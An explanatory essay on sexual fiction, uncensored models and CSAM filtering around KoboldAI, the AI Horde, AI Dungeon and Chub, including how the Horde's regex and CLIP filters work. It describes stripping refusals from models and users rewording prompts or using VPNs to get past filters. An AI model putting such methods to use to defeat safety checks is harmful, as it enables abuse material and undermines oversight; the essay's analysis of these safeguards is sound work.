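# Adult Fiction, Uncensored Models and Abuse Filtering in KoboldAI and the AI Horde

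## KoboldAI, the AI Horde and the AI Dungeon dispute of 2021

KoboldAI is a community that makes free software of the same name for writing stories and chatting with language models. The AI Horde is a free service that passes requests for text and images to volunteers' computers. A pseudonymous developer, db0, built its first version in 2022 for people whose computers were too weak to run KoboldAI's models. Both projects allow sexual fiction about adults, and KoboldAI has published models trained on erotica. The AI Horde bans child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and filters for it automatically. People disagree about whether that term covers fictional children, how much a filter should catch, and who is responsible for the output when the software, the model, the server and the computer that runs the model all belong to different people. Several of these disagreements had already arisen in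 2021 over AI Dungeon, a commercial game.

### Models, prompts and whose computer they run on

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text supplied by a person, called the prompt. It uses statistical patterns learned from its training text, often billions of words from the web, and adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion also starts from a prompt but produces a picture.

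Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, so that its output more closely resembles those texts. The effect can be strong. KoboldAI warns that models tuned on text adventures overuse the word "You", because the stories they were trained on address the player.

A trained model is a file that can range in size from about two gigabytes to hundreds of gigabytes. Anyone who has the file and a good enough graphics card can run the model at home, where their text doesn't have to leave the machine and nobody else can alter the model. A company that sells access keeps the file to itself. Customers send their prompts to the company's servers, where it can read or filter them, and it can also cut off a customer's access. AI Dungeon's players depended on two such companies.

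### The AI Dungeon dispute

Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. The game had more than a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. It first ran on a model that OpenAI had released openly. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold as a service. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude. Many players came to value the game for its sex scenes. From its first months, some players also noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenarios, and they posted warnings.

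According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system showed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to produce stories of sexual encounters involving children, and OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude gave a different order of events in *OpenAI and Filters*, a later AI Dungeon help page, writing that it had found such stories among those players were publishing and had started the conversation with OpenAI itself. By this account, OpenAI then changed its content policy and gave Latitude a choice between building a filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own because it feared a shutdown.

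Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April without telling anyone. Players writing sexual scenes began seeing an error message instead of the next passage. The next day the company explained that the test targeted sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy content such as "loli", sexualised childlike characters in the style of Japanese comics.

The filter also flagged harmless text. Mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning, which suggests that the filter reacted to ages without checking what they described. One player told VICE, in *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, that the game would not let a mother hug her children goodbye before work. The same player had a story about a ballerina's twisted ankle flagged just after a swear word. Other players posted passages that the filter should have blocked but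 didn't. Screenshots from angry customers can't establish how often the filter erred, but Latitude later conceded that it was "poorly executed" and that false alarms had made writing difficult even for players who understood the policy.

People were angrier about privacy. Latitude said its staff would review flagged stories and might read a player's other stories if a flag looked correct. Most of this writing was private, and a lot of it was sexual. A player who found a security hole in the game downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April. In a sample of 188,000, 31 percent contained words suggesting explicit sex. Two players told VICE that they used explicit scenes as a kind of therapy. One, who was working through childhood sexual abuse, compared the change to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom".

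Players who spoke to the press accepted that Latitude had to moderate but objected to how it did so, and they generally did not defend the banned material. Some also expected the rules to expand to other content. One wrote on the day of the test that almost everyone could accept a ban on underage content, but that the problem was how arbitrarily enforcement would expand afterwards.

Latitude later said that players often had not written the offending text. I think this is a further and more damaging objection to any system that punishes users, because when a person and a model write a story together, a flagged sentence is weak evidence of what the person wanted. Players had discovered unsafe material in Latitude's fine-tuning data. The company removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe material. The game therefore kept producing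 forbidden passages unprompted, and an automatic system banned some players for them.

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. It traced them to Taskup, a company it had never hired. According to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI had sent story data to a labelling vendor without Latitude's knowledge, to collect examples of sexual text about children and get better at detecting it. The vendor used Taskup, and a single Taskup contractor posted the excerpts. The contractor also claimed to have details that could identify a player, who may have typed real names and places into an adventure. Latitude delayed telling its players, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its announcements. The fear that strangers would read private stories had come true within five weeks,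 as a result of an effort to detect abuse.

Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021 and later changed its main model supplier. Under the policy in AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, it restricts the model instead of moderating unpublished single-player stories. The game generates several candidate replies at each turn and delivers one that passes a filter against content promoting or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children. If none passes, the player gets a notice, with no penalty and no human review. This protects players who trigger the filter by accident, but it also lets someone who deliberately seeks such text try again as often as they like. Published stories remain subject to community rules.

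### KoboldAI's software

The oldest date in an early public copy of KoboldAI's code is 2 May 2021, six days after Latitude's test began. In the accompanying readme, KoboldAI (2021) described a browser-based front end for writing prompts and reading results that would be smoother to use than the command-line tools of the time. It could run a model on the user's own computer or connect to a remote one. It could also import saved AI Dungeon adventures with a separate download tool.

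The readme does not mention the filter or the quarrel. It describes the main conveniences as already "roughed in", so the work may well have started earlier. The closest anyone in these circles came to stating a cause was in 2022, when db0 wrote in *The KoboldAI Horde* that AI Dungeon had "imploded" through its own actions and left many people "without a home". That remark explains who might want db0's new service, but not why anyone founded KoboldAI. Players were certainly looking for alternatives in May 2021, when a Utah Business reporter watched the chat server of NovelAI, a commercial rival that had not yet released anything, grow from nothing to over 6,000 members in a few days.

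KoboldAI's later software has three modes. In novel mode the user and the model take turns writing a story, adventure mode works much like AI Dungeon, and chatbot mode lets the user talk with a character. The community's model list sorts fine-tuned models by purpose and includes one that imitates AI Dungeon and several for erotica. Users can run a model at home on a graphics card or, more slowly, on an ordinary processor. They can also use Google's Colab computers or a paid service such as OpenAI's. KoboldAI states in *This old subdomain is retired* that it hosts no models itself. A story's privacy therefore depends on which of these options the user chooses.

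### How a request travels through the AI Horde

db0 was making a video game, Hypnagonia, and wanted KoboldAI to write stories for it. Few players owned the hardware, and he could not pay a company for everyone's text. His answer was to let people with idle graphics cards serve people without them, an arrangement that AI Horde's *What is the AI-Horde?* compares to Folding@home, in which volunteers lend computing power to medical research.

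A person who wants text or a picture, called the requester, starts in a front end. The AI Horde site lists about 90 front ends and other tools, including KoboldAI Lite and SillyTavern for text and Artbot for images. The front end sends the prompt, the chosen model and the settings to the AI Horde's central server, which does not generate the text or picture itself. The server checks that the settings are within bounds, splits the request into jobs (a request for four pictures becomes four jobs) and puts them in a queue.

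Workers, the volunteers' machines, repeatedly poll the server for jobs. When a job suits the models a worker offers, the server sends that worker the prompt and an identification number. The worker loads the model and generates the result. If the result is an image, the worker also checks it for illegal content. The AI Horde documentation describes this check as unconditional, whereas the filter for ordinary adult images runs only when the requester asks for it. The worker then returns the result to the server, and the front end, which has been polling the server, collects it. If a worker drops out before finishing, the server gives the job to another.

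The AI Horde gives requesters with more kudos an earlier place in the queue. Workers earn these points for each finished job and for every ten minutes online, and requesters spend them. The baseline is 10 kudos for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels at 50 processing steps, or for 80 tokens from a small language model. People with no kudos can still use the service but wait longer, and the most demanding jobs require a sufficient balance. Nobody may buy or sell kudos, although donors receive some as thanks, which the core developers offset with kudos from their own workers. According to AI Horde's *Kudos*, anonymous users make most of the requests that workers fulfil, so for most of its traffic the server has no individual account to suspend.

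Each party along the way has access to something different:

| Party | What it can see | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Front end on the requester's own device | The prompt, the result, and which worker did the job | The volunteer's other jobs |
| Bot or other go-between on someone else's server | The request, and the requester's account key if they use one | |
| Central server | The prompt and the requester's internet address | |
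| Worker | The prompt and the result | Who sent the request |

The bottom row needs a qualification, because volunteers could read the text they process. The standard worker software does not show it to them, but the code is open, and SillyTavern's *AI Horde* warns that a malicious volunteer could alter it to record prompts and replies. Requesters can lower this risk, but not remove it, by using only "trusted" workers, whose owners have served for at least a week and earned substantial kudos. Withholding the sender's identity does not help if the prompt contains real names, a weakness that the Taskup leak also exposed. db0 acknowledged this privacy risk at the launch, advising that it might be a deal-breaker for people who wrote "really steamy stuff" or stories about real people. He also wrote then that the service stored no prompts, but AI Horde's *Privacy Policy* (2024) allows it to collect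 data that can include internet addresses and image prompts.

### One horde from two

The KoboldAI Horde opened in September 2022 and at first attracted little use. Stable Diffusion had just come out, and db0 copied his code to make a second service for images, the Stable Horde, which soon took up nearly all his time. The two codebases diverged. By early 2023 traffic on the neglected text service was climbing, and db0 thought this was probably because KoboldAI Lite had made it easy to use. He expected the old code to fail, so he spent a weekend rewriting the system to let a single server handle both text and image workers. In February 2023 he announced the result in *Merging of the Hordes. The AI Horde is live!* He later created Haidra, now a registered non-profit in Luxembourg, to run the service separately from KoboldAI.

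KoboldAI's lead developer, Henky, said in *AI Horde to receive NLNet grant!*, a collection of db0's posts from 2023, that the Horde had turned KoboldAI "from personal software to an online platform". He added that model makers now used it to test new models before release.

The Horde at first produced far more images than texts. In *State of the AI Horde* (2023), db0 reported that workers produced about 11.5 million images and 1.2 million texts in the month after the merger, with daily averages of some 356,000 images and 45,000 texts. Text requests now outnumber images. AI Horde's *Our Mission* gives running totals of over 170 million images and more than 250 million text requests, with daily traffic in the tens of thousands for images and the hundreds of thousands for text. The two counts represent different amounts of work, since a text in early 2023 averaged only about 90 tokens, or a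 short paragraph, and one evening's chat can take dozens of requests.

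## Adult models and uncensored models

"Uncensored" has at least four meanings in arguments about models like KoboldAI's. It can describe a model that was never trained to refuse requests, a model with extra training on sexual writing, or a model that someone altered to stop it refusing. It can also describe a service that runs any of these without checking the prompts or the results. A complaint or defence that is fair about one of them may be wrong about another.

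### Four meanings of the word

A base model is trained only to continue text and hasn't been taught to refuse anything, so it will generally continue a sex scene as readily as any other passage. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and OPT, the starting points for many of KoboldAI's models, are base models. KoboldAI labels them "Generic" in its model list and warns that they need more handholding than models tuned for one kind of writing.

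An adult model has had further training on sexual writing and produces it readily, sometimes when the user wanted something else. If its makers started from a base model, they had no refusals to remove.

Refusals come from a later stage of training, in which a developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for malware. Most major models that anyone can download now come with this training. Other people can undo much of it by training the model further or by directly changing the numbers in its file. The aim is to stop the model refusing, and the alteration need not teach it anything about sex. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of models and applications on two large sharing sites, uses "uncensored" only for models altered to stop them refusing.

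Finally, a service may lack an outside filter, a separate program that reads prompts or results and blocks some of them. Filters work independently of a model's refusals. The AI Horde runs adult models behind a filter, and someone at home can run without a filter a model that still refuses sexual requests. Latitude's warning about an "8-year-old laptop" came from an outside filter, so removing the model's refusals would not have prevented it.

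### Erebus, Nerys, Pygmalion and Dolphin

Erebus is an adult model that KoboldAI calls its community's "flagship NSFW model". A member known as Mr. Seeker made it as the successor to Shinen, which was trained on stories from an erotica website. Versions of Erebus are built on several sizes of OPT, on GPT-NeoX, and on Mistral 7B, a smaller and more recent model.

Each version has a model card, a page where its makers describe it. According to KoboldAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B-Erebus*, that version was trained on six collections of adult text. They include highly rated stories from two erotica sites, a private set of X-rated stories, novels with an adult rating, and material from SoFurry, a site for fiction about animal characters. Genre labels on the stories let users steer the model towards a particular genre.

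The Mistral version draws on eight collections totaling about 2.3 billion tokens. Literotica stories previously needed a reader rating of at least 4.5 out of 5 to be included, but KoboldAI's *Mistral-7B-Erebus* gives a new minimum of 3.0.

Both cards warn in capitals that the model is not suitable for minors and will output X-rated content, and both mention a "very strong NSFW bias". The warning is about who may use the model, and neither card mentions screening the training stories for underage characters. That is a significant omission given AI Dungeon's trouble with unsafe training text.

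The Mistral card also carries the tag "not-for-all-audiences", a label on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files. The tag informs visitors about the model but doesn't change the file, so it has no effect on anyone who runs a copy elsewhere. KoboldAI also turned off the option to try the model on the site, so visitors have to download it or find a service that runs it.

Mr. Seeker also made Nerys, which KoboldAI describes as "heavily biased towards SFW novel writing" (SFW means "safe for work"). Its training text was mostly novels, with some material for text adventures and a little of Shinen's erotica. Nerys writes sex scenes less often, but nothing in KoboldAI's description suggests that it would refuse to write one. Another member blended Nerys and Erebus into Nerybus, which keeps Erebus's knowledge of erotica but leans towards ordinary novels, so the difference between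 adult and general fiction models is one of degree.

Pygmalion 6B is harder to classify. KoboldAI lists it under both "NSFW" and "Chat", with a warning that it will produce X-rated text "under certain circumstances". A separate group, PygmalionAI, built it from GPT-J to test whether a small model could hold a conversation in character. The group trained it further on only 56 megabytes of dialogue, some of which was partly machine-written.

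None of these descriptions mentions removing refusals, and Erebus's makers had no need to remove them. Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition is an uncensored model, but not an adult one. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned it from the creator of the Dolphin series, who started with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and reduced its refusals, reportedly to 2.2 percent. 10a Labs found that developers have put Venice's service or this model into chatbots, coding assistants and security tools.

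### What people ran on the AI Horde in 2023

Both adult and general models were popular on the AI Horde. The March and May figures below come from db0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* (2023), and the July figures come from *State of the AI Horde*. The figures cover only the ten most-used text models in each month.

| | March 2023 | May 2023 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts generated | 1.24 million | 3.5 million | about 3 million |
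| Pygmalion 6B | 52.4% | 44.5% | 36.4% |
| Erebus, all sizes in the top ten | 21.7% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Nerybus, all sizes in the top ten | about 8% | about 9% | 6.4% |
| Nerys, all sizes in the top ten | 4.6% | not in top ten | not in top ten |

The March figures count which model did each job, not what it wrote, so the combined Pygmalion and Erebus share of three quarters doesn't measure how much of the text was sexual. Pygmalion can hold an ordinary conversation, and KoboldAI even advised writers to use an NSFW model for a clean story if nothing better was available, provided they corrected it more often. Nerys and the base models could also write sex scenes, and the figures would not show it.

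Counting by request further skews the shares. Chats take many requests, so one talkative Pygmalion user could outweigh several people writing long stories with Erebus. Requesters could also choose only among the models that volunteers offered. The shares are good evidence that chat and erotica models mattered to the service, but they don't reliably indicate how much of the output was sexual.

Text output nearly tripled between March and May. db0 thought this made sense because Google had started banning Pygmalion from Colab, where many hobbyists ran models they couldn't run at home. PygmalionAI told users on *gradio ui*, the page for its prototype chat program, that Google had banned "any mention of 'PygmalionAI'" and that they should look for other ways to use its models.

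The notice gives no reason. The explanation that circulated among Pygmalion users was the computing power their chats used, and Colab continued to run other models. Google bars some uses of free Colab machines but lifts such restrictions for paying customers, which also fits a concern about cost better than one about sex.

db0's own numbers neither confirm nor refute his view. The four Pygmalion versions in May's top ten produced about 1.9 million texts, against 650,000 from Pygmalion 6B in March. That accounts for a little over half of the Horde's growth, but Pygmalion already had a little over half of the traffic. If people leaving Colab had caused most of the increase, and had stayed loyal to Pygmalion, its share should have risen noticeably.

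### Uncensored models by 2026

Many hobbyists and a small industry now alter models to remove refusals. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. The number of originals published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after a tool automated the work in late 2025.

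10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing program code, and identified 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. General chatbots made up 37 percent. Only 92 applications, or under 6 percent, were for sexual roleplay or sexual stories, and most had attracted little attention. 10a Labs classed 25 percent of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and malware.

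These counts are uncertain because GPT-5 sorted the entries in a single pass, no person checked its decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. GPT-5 classed the remaining 75 percent of applications as "ambiguous". There was no class for harmless applications, although document-processing programs were among the most common types. The malicious class also included content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could cover much adult fiction if read strictly. The most popular sexual chatbot in the survey ran on a model built for explicit content, so the count of applications seems to mix adult models with uncensored ones.

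Program code on GitHub is also a poor guide to what people do with models in private. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Roleplay made up about 52 percent of the tokens that went through models with downloadable files, and programming 15 to 20 percent. The roleplay category combines role-playing games, adult material and creative dialogue, so its share is not a direct measure of demand for what KoboldAI's users do. An automatic classifier assigned the labels from about 0.25 percent of prompts, taken from customers who had agreed to share them. The data do not cover models that people run at home.

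The same data are evidence that roleplay does not depend on uncensored models. Proprietary models still handled about 42 percent of OpenRouter's roleplay in late 2025, down from about 70 percent in May.

The best source on why people use uncensored models is *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 134 posts and their comments on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own hardware. Members complained of "paternalistic" company safeguards and wanted to set their own standards. They used uncensored models for everything from horror stories to erotic roleplay, and defended the roleplay as an outlet and as safer than conventional pornography. Enthusiasts who post on a forum are not typical users, and their belief is not evidence that erotic roleplay is safer.

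### The arguments for and against

People who defend these models usually start with fiction. Adults may legally write and read explicit stories about adults, and many want help writing them. Makers of erotic chatbots interviewed in 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality* used them to develop characters and to explore desires they would have been embarrassed to raise with a partner. One wrote chatbot versions of his own characters to help him in erotic roleplay with other people.

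This is a good argument for Erebus but a weaker one for Dolphin, because writing erotica doesn't require a model that will also help with fraud. But most of the strongest downloadable models are released with refusals built in. A writer who wants to use one may need an altered copy, unless the developer also publishes a base version on which someone can build an adult model, as KoboldAI did with Mistral.

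Wrongful refusals also affect people with no interest in erotica. Horror writers need to depict violence, and a model that mistakes a murder scene for a murder plan is useless to them. One r/LocalLLaMA member compared such a model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Developers could teach models to refuse more accurately, which would help horror writers without helping fraudsters. But the writers would have to wait for a company to act, and the company may have commercial reasons to avoid sex and gore altogether. Some chatbot makers claim that filtering makes a model worse at everything, but the ones who spoke to 404 Media offered no measurements.

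Privacy depends on where a model runs, not on whether it refuses requests, although defenders of uncensored models often conflate the two. A chatbot maker told 404 Media that with a company's service there was always a risk of "someone on the other side reading what you write". After the AI Dungeon leak, that worry seems reasonable. But a cautious model is just as private as Dolphin if both run on the user's own computer, whereas a prompt for Erebus on the AI Horde goes to a stranger's machine. Critics can fairly point out that privacy also protects people who write sexual content about children.

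Critics point to the hacking and fraud tools in the GitHub survey as evidence that the harm goes well beyond fiction. Members of r/LocalLLaMA answered that bad actors will exist with or without the models. That is true, but the models may still affect how many people can do harm and how easily. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new uncensored models and coincided with the spread of software that installs a model with one command, so ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the supply of models. None of this is strong evidence against a model like Erebus, whose extra training consists of erotica.

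Every kind of downloadable model is open to the objection that nobody can recall it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, spread over different accounts and websites. One account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey collected its data, but other copies of the account's models were still circulating. If a popular model was found to write sexual scenes about children unprompted, its maker could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the old one.

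Many users want this permanence. Latitude changed AI Dungeon overnight, and Google's ban left Pygmalion users looking for an alternative. A model file on a user's own disk is safe from both. Members of r/LocalLLaMA also warned that driving models off well-known sites would push people towards less trustworthy downloads. They may well be right about the risk to downloaders, but their warning does not address the worry about a model that ought to be withdrawn.

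### Chub and sexual text about minors

The hardest case for text is Chub AI, a website where users share written scenarios and play them out with a chatbot. Its founder, who goes by Lore, started it after Character.AI, a mainstream chatbot site, restricted sexual chats. In July 2023 Chub added its own paid chat service, built on Llama 2, a model whose files Meta had published. Weiss and Sternlicht reported in Fortune (*Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, 2024) that Chub offered more than 500 scenarios involving the sexual abuse or sexualisation of children, and that these were its most popular.

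Lore said he did not moderate the text that users submitted, though he claimed to moderate the accompanying pictures "heavily". He compared Chub to Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction library that has faced similar complaints for years. He also argued that if people who want this material can have it without a real child being involved, that is "just unilaterally good".

The experts Fortune consulted disagreed about that last claim. Jacob Appel, a psychiatrist at Mount Sinai, was reluctant to regulate because such chatbots might have "an important protective value for real children", but said it was too early for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, a criminologist at the University of New Haven, feared the chatbots would lower the barrier to abuse. Neither prediction came with data, so Lore's confidence was unjustified. The fan-fiction comparison also leaves out that Chub sold a service that produced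 new stories on request, for as little as $5 a month, whereas an archive stores stories people have already written.

People who defend adult models often argue that erotic text is acceptable because no real person takes part. Chub makes this argument awkward for them, because it is also Lore's reasoning and applies whatever the age of the characters. People who argue instead that adults should be free to write about adults can support Erebus and still want Chub's scenarios removed. The warnings on KoboldAI's model cards cover only the user's age, so they don't show which position the makers hold.

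The models Chub used did not make its scenarios inevitable. Janitor AI, another site for explicit roleplay, banned sexualised minors in its terms, although Weiss and Sternlicht found that users could still engage in roleplay involving them. Chub also had a written ban by the time Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned it in 2025. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers July to September of that year, eSafety found that Chub was not checking prompts and results across all its models and had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Chub said that it removed abuse images it detected in prompts, reported them to the authorities and deleted the accounts. It received 47 confirmed reports of child abuse material in those three months, all from specialist flaggers and all about drawings.

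Australia's definition of such material includes text and anything a model generates, so Chub's stories would not have been exempt there just because, as Lore said, no real child was involved. Chub withdrew from the country after the regulator sent it questions.

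## How the AI Horde filters sexual images of children

The AI Horde allows pornographic pictures of adults and non-sexual pictures of children, but bans all sexual pictures of children. db0 wrote in *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* (2023) that he had made this a rule from the start because it was unclear whether generating such pictures for personal use was legal, and he preferred to be safe. He calls all of them CSAM, including drawings, though some of his readers rejected that usage.

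### From word lists to checking pictures

db0 built up the safeguards over about six months. The exact dates below come from AI Horde's *Latest news*, a log of changes to the service. The earlier ones are estimates from the order of db0's blog posts.

| In place by | Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Volunteers' settings and word lists | Let each volunteer refuse or censor adult jobs |
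| Late 2022 | Logging of suspicious prompts | Flags the account and internet address, and records the request |
| About January 2023 | VPN limits | Stop most people from hiding their address |
| 23 January 2023 | Stricter rules for adult image models | Bar general words for young people from prompts to those models |
| Early March 2023 | Regex filter, by then very large | Searches each prompt for set patterns of words |
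| 10 March 2023 | CLIP check | Examines each finished picture |
| 13 March 2023 | Prompt replacement, if the front end asks for it | Rewrites a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it |

Volunteers could set controls for their own comfort. Some did not want their computers to make adult pictures at all. Others accepted adult jobs but listed words they thought never belonged in pornography, and any prompt containing one of those words triggered the censor. A software change had broken this arrangement, and db0 announced its repair in *NSFW filter is back!*. The same post introduced a measure that volunteers could not switch off. When a prompt contained certain combinations of words, the server would flag the sender's account and address and log the request. db0 hoped the logging would discourage such requests.

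Logging users' addresses is a weak deterrent if they can hide them with a VPN, which sends their traffic through another computer. In *Testing if images in my blogposts will appear on mastodon*, db0 explained that he restricted VPNs to stop people from sending or requesting illegal material. He exempted anyone who supported the project with a monthly payment, because a bank account tied to a username gave him another way to block them.

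Blocking addresses also affects people who did nothing wrong. The Horde's own bot on Discord, a chat platform, passed on requests from many chat servers that db0 did not control. When some people on those servers tried to make forbidden pictures, the Horde banned the bot's address. According to *Merging of the Hordes*, the bot then stopped making pictures for all its users, and this happened more than once.

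In January 2023, db0 barred general words for young people from prompts to adult image models, because these models were producing what he called "unethical" content even when the prompt had not asked for it. AI Dungeon had faced a similar problem. People also use some of the barred words for adults, so users had to choose clearly adult words or switch to another model.

By March the regex filter had become a burden. Users kept rewording their prompts, and image models respond to many more phrasings than a list of patterns can cover. db0 kept adding patterns, but broader ones would also have blocked more harmless requests. He called it "inherently a losing game" and turned to checking the generated images, because the wording of the prompt matters much less there.

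He kept the regex filter in front of the new check. By default, the server rejects any prompt the filter catches and temporarily blocks the sender's address. Since 13 March 2023, a front end can instead ask the server to remove or replace the references to children and add instructions steering the model away from them. This works only for prompts of up to 500 characters. AI Horde introduced the option mainly for people who turn a language model's text into pictures and may not have written the offending words themselves.

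### The optional filter and the compulsory one

The CSAM filter is separate from the Horde's NSFW filter, which holds back sexually explicit or suggestive pictures. The Horde keeps the NSFW filter on permanently for teachers' and schools' accounts, but most other users can choose whether to use it.

No requester can turn off the CSAM filter. The code in AI Horde's *safety* immediately censors any result that a check has marked as CSAM. It consults the settings for nudity, violence and other content only if the result has not been marked. The two filters evidently confuse people, since AI Horde's list of common questions includes why a picture might still be censored for someone who requested adult content.

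### How the CLIP check works

CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. It turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A higher score means the phrase fits the picture better, but the score is not a probability, so a picture that scores 0.18 for a word meaning "child" does not have an 18 percent chance of showing one.

After a worker generates a picture, its software uses CLIP to score the picture against two groups of words, one related to childhood and the other to sexual content. The software censors the picture only if it scores high enough in both groups, so the Horde can allow a picture of a playground or a pornographic picture of adults.

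The filter has to correct for some of CLIP's mistaken associations. db0 noticed that pictures of pregnant women scored high on a word for very young children, so the filter regularly blocked naked pregnant women. He added a pregnancy score to reduce these false positives.

The software also checks the prompt and adds about 0.05 to the childhood score if the wording suggests the user wants a childlike figure. Most words score between 0.13 and 0.22, according to db0, so the addition is more than half the width of the usual range.

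Suppose the threshold for childhood were 0.20, a figure invented for this example. CLIP has classified a picture as sexual and given it a childhood score of 0.18. With ordinary wording, the picture passes. Suspicious wording raises the score to 0.23, and the software blocks the picture. A sexual picture with a childhood score of 0.13 would rise only to 0.18 and still pass.

This uses the prompt's wording better than a plain word filter does. Latitude's filter could check only the words, whereas a picture of an "8-year-old laptop" would score low for both childhood and sex whatever the prompt said. But the Horde's regex filter runs before there is a picture to check, so the CLIP check can't undo the rejection of a harmless prompt. The addition can also cause the CLIP check to flag a picture of a youthful-looking adult if a listed word appears in the prompt for an innocent reason.

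When a picture fails the check, the software deletes it and sends a warning image in its place. AI Horde lists human review as a further layer after prompt and picture analysis, but does not explain when a person looks at a case or what they see.

### How often the filter is wrong

db0 reported "very few false positives" in his own tests, most of them in anime, a style in which he thought every woman looked extraordinarily young. He did not publish an error rate or the number of pictures he had tested. Nor did he estimate how many forbidden pictures got through. He expected some to, and hoped only that the filters together would frustrate persistent abusers enough to drive them away.

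A volunteer who ran a worker objected in the comments under db0's announcement. He said his own prompts asked for older women and avoided youthful words, but the filter had still blocked one picture out of dozens, and he was thinking of withdrawing his computer from the Horde. If his account is right, his wording probably did not raise the score. Either CLIP misjudged the picture or the image model drew someone younger than he had asked for. A single complaint can't establish an error rate, but it does show that careful wording doesn't always prevent a false alarm.

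He was more upset about the record than about the lost picture. He wrote that somewhere there were now logs of his prompt and the image with a "CSAM" tag and his username. Current documentation suggests he was partly right. The software deletes the blocked picture, but the worker is supposed to report to the server that it rejected the job as CSAM. AI Horde's privacy policy says it may keep prompts and addresses for longer when it needs them for security, and may disclose personal data to the authorities when the law requires it. Moderators can clear a user's "suspicion" points on request, but the documentation describes no way to contest a blocked picture.

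At the Horde's early-2023 average of 356,378 images a day, even a filter that wrongly blocked only 1 percent would stop about 3,564 pictures a day. The 1 percent is only an example, and people who make adult pictures would trigger the filter much more often than people who make landscapes, who should almost never trigger it.

Anime is also a larger exception than db0's remark implies. Three anime models, Anything Diffusion, Hentai Diffusion and Counterfeit, made nearly 1.7 million pictures, about 14 percent of the Horde's total, in the month covered by his May 2023 report in *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*. Many of those pictures won't have been sexual, but a filter that works well except on anime has a serious weakness on a service where anime is so popular.

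### What the check costs

Another commenter asked when the Horde would use more computing power to censor pictures than to make them. A regex filter takes almost no time, but the CLIP check runs a second AI model on every picture, including the great majority that are unobjectionable.

The Horde has not published how much computation the check takes, but kudos rates give a rough idea. A volunteer earns 10 kudos for making a standard picture and between 1 and 3 for a separate job such as analysing or touching up an existing one. This suggests that a check takes perhaps a tenth to a third as much computation as making a picture. The CLIP check probably takes less than that, because the worker already has the picture in memory and CLIP only has to examine it, whereas an image model has to process a picture dozens of times to produce it. The commenter's tipping point therefore seems a long way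 off.

Memory is the more practical problem. CLIP takes up about 1.2 gigabytes on disk, and a worker has to load it alongside a much larger image model. When db0 restored the NSFW filter in 2022, he warned that the extra memory use could crash some volunteers' workers and suggested that they offer fewer models. The added memory use therefore limits what volunteers with old graphics cards can contribute.

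### Reuse in other software

The Horde's developers have packaged the check as a code library that other programs can use. According to AI Horde's *horde-safety*, a program gives the library a picture, along with the prompt and details of the image model if it has them. The library returns separate results for whether the picture is anime, whether it is NSFW and whether it is CSAM.

The library can load a second classifier, DeepDanbooru, which the developers say "significantly improves results for anime images", though they give no figures. This seems to be a response to the weakness db0 found in 2023, when he wrote that he might make specific filters for realistic, anime and animal-character models. DeepDanbooru is optional, and using it requires another 614-megabyte download and adds to the memory problem.

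Later in 2023, db0 adapted the approach for Lemmy, forum software that runs on many independent servers. Accounts had been posting real child abuse images to popular forums. Lemmy servers copy pictures from one another, so a single upload could leave illegal files on many machines, and some administrators had stopped accepting images or shut down their servers. db0's tool, fedi-safety, could search a server's stored pictures and delete suspected CSAM. He then extended it to check new pictures before the server stored them.

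He estimated that the rate of false alarms was below 1 percent, but admitted that his calculation was rough. Asked how he had tested the tool, he said he had tested it enough to convince himself and hoped somebody would study it rigorously. The figure does not apply to the Horde, because forum users mostly post memes, photographs and screenshots, while a large share of the Horde's pictures come from models made for anime or pornography. An uploaded photograph also has no prompt that can be used to adjust the score.

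When abusive images are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it seldom flags harmless images. If people upload 100,000 pictures to a forum and ten are abusive, a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will flag about 1,000 of them and at most ten abusive ones, so about 99 of every 100 flags will be wrong. db0 told administrators that most or all of their hits would probably be mistakes, so a person would have to review them before anyone reported a user.

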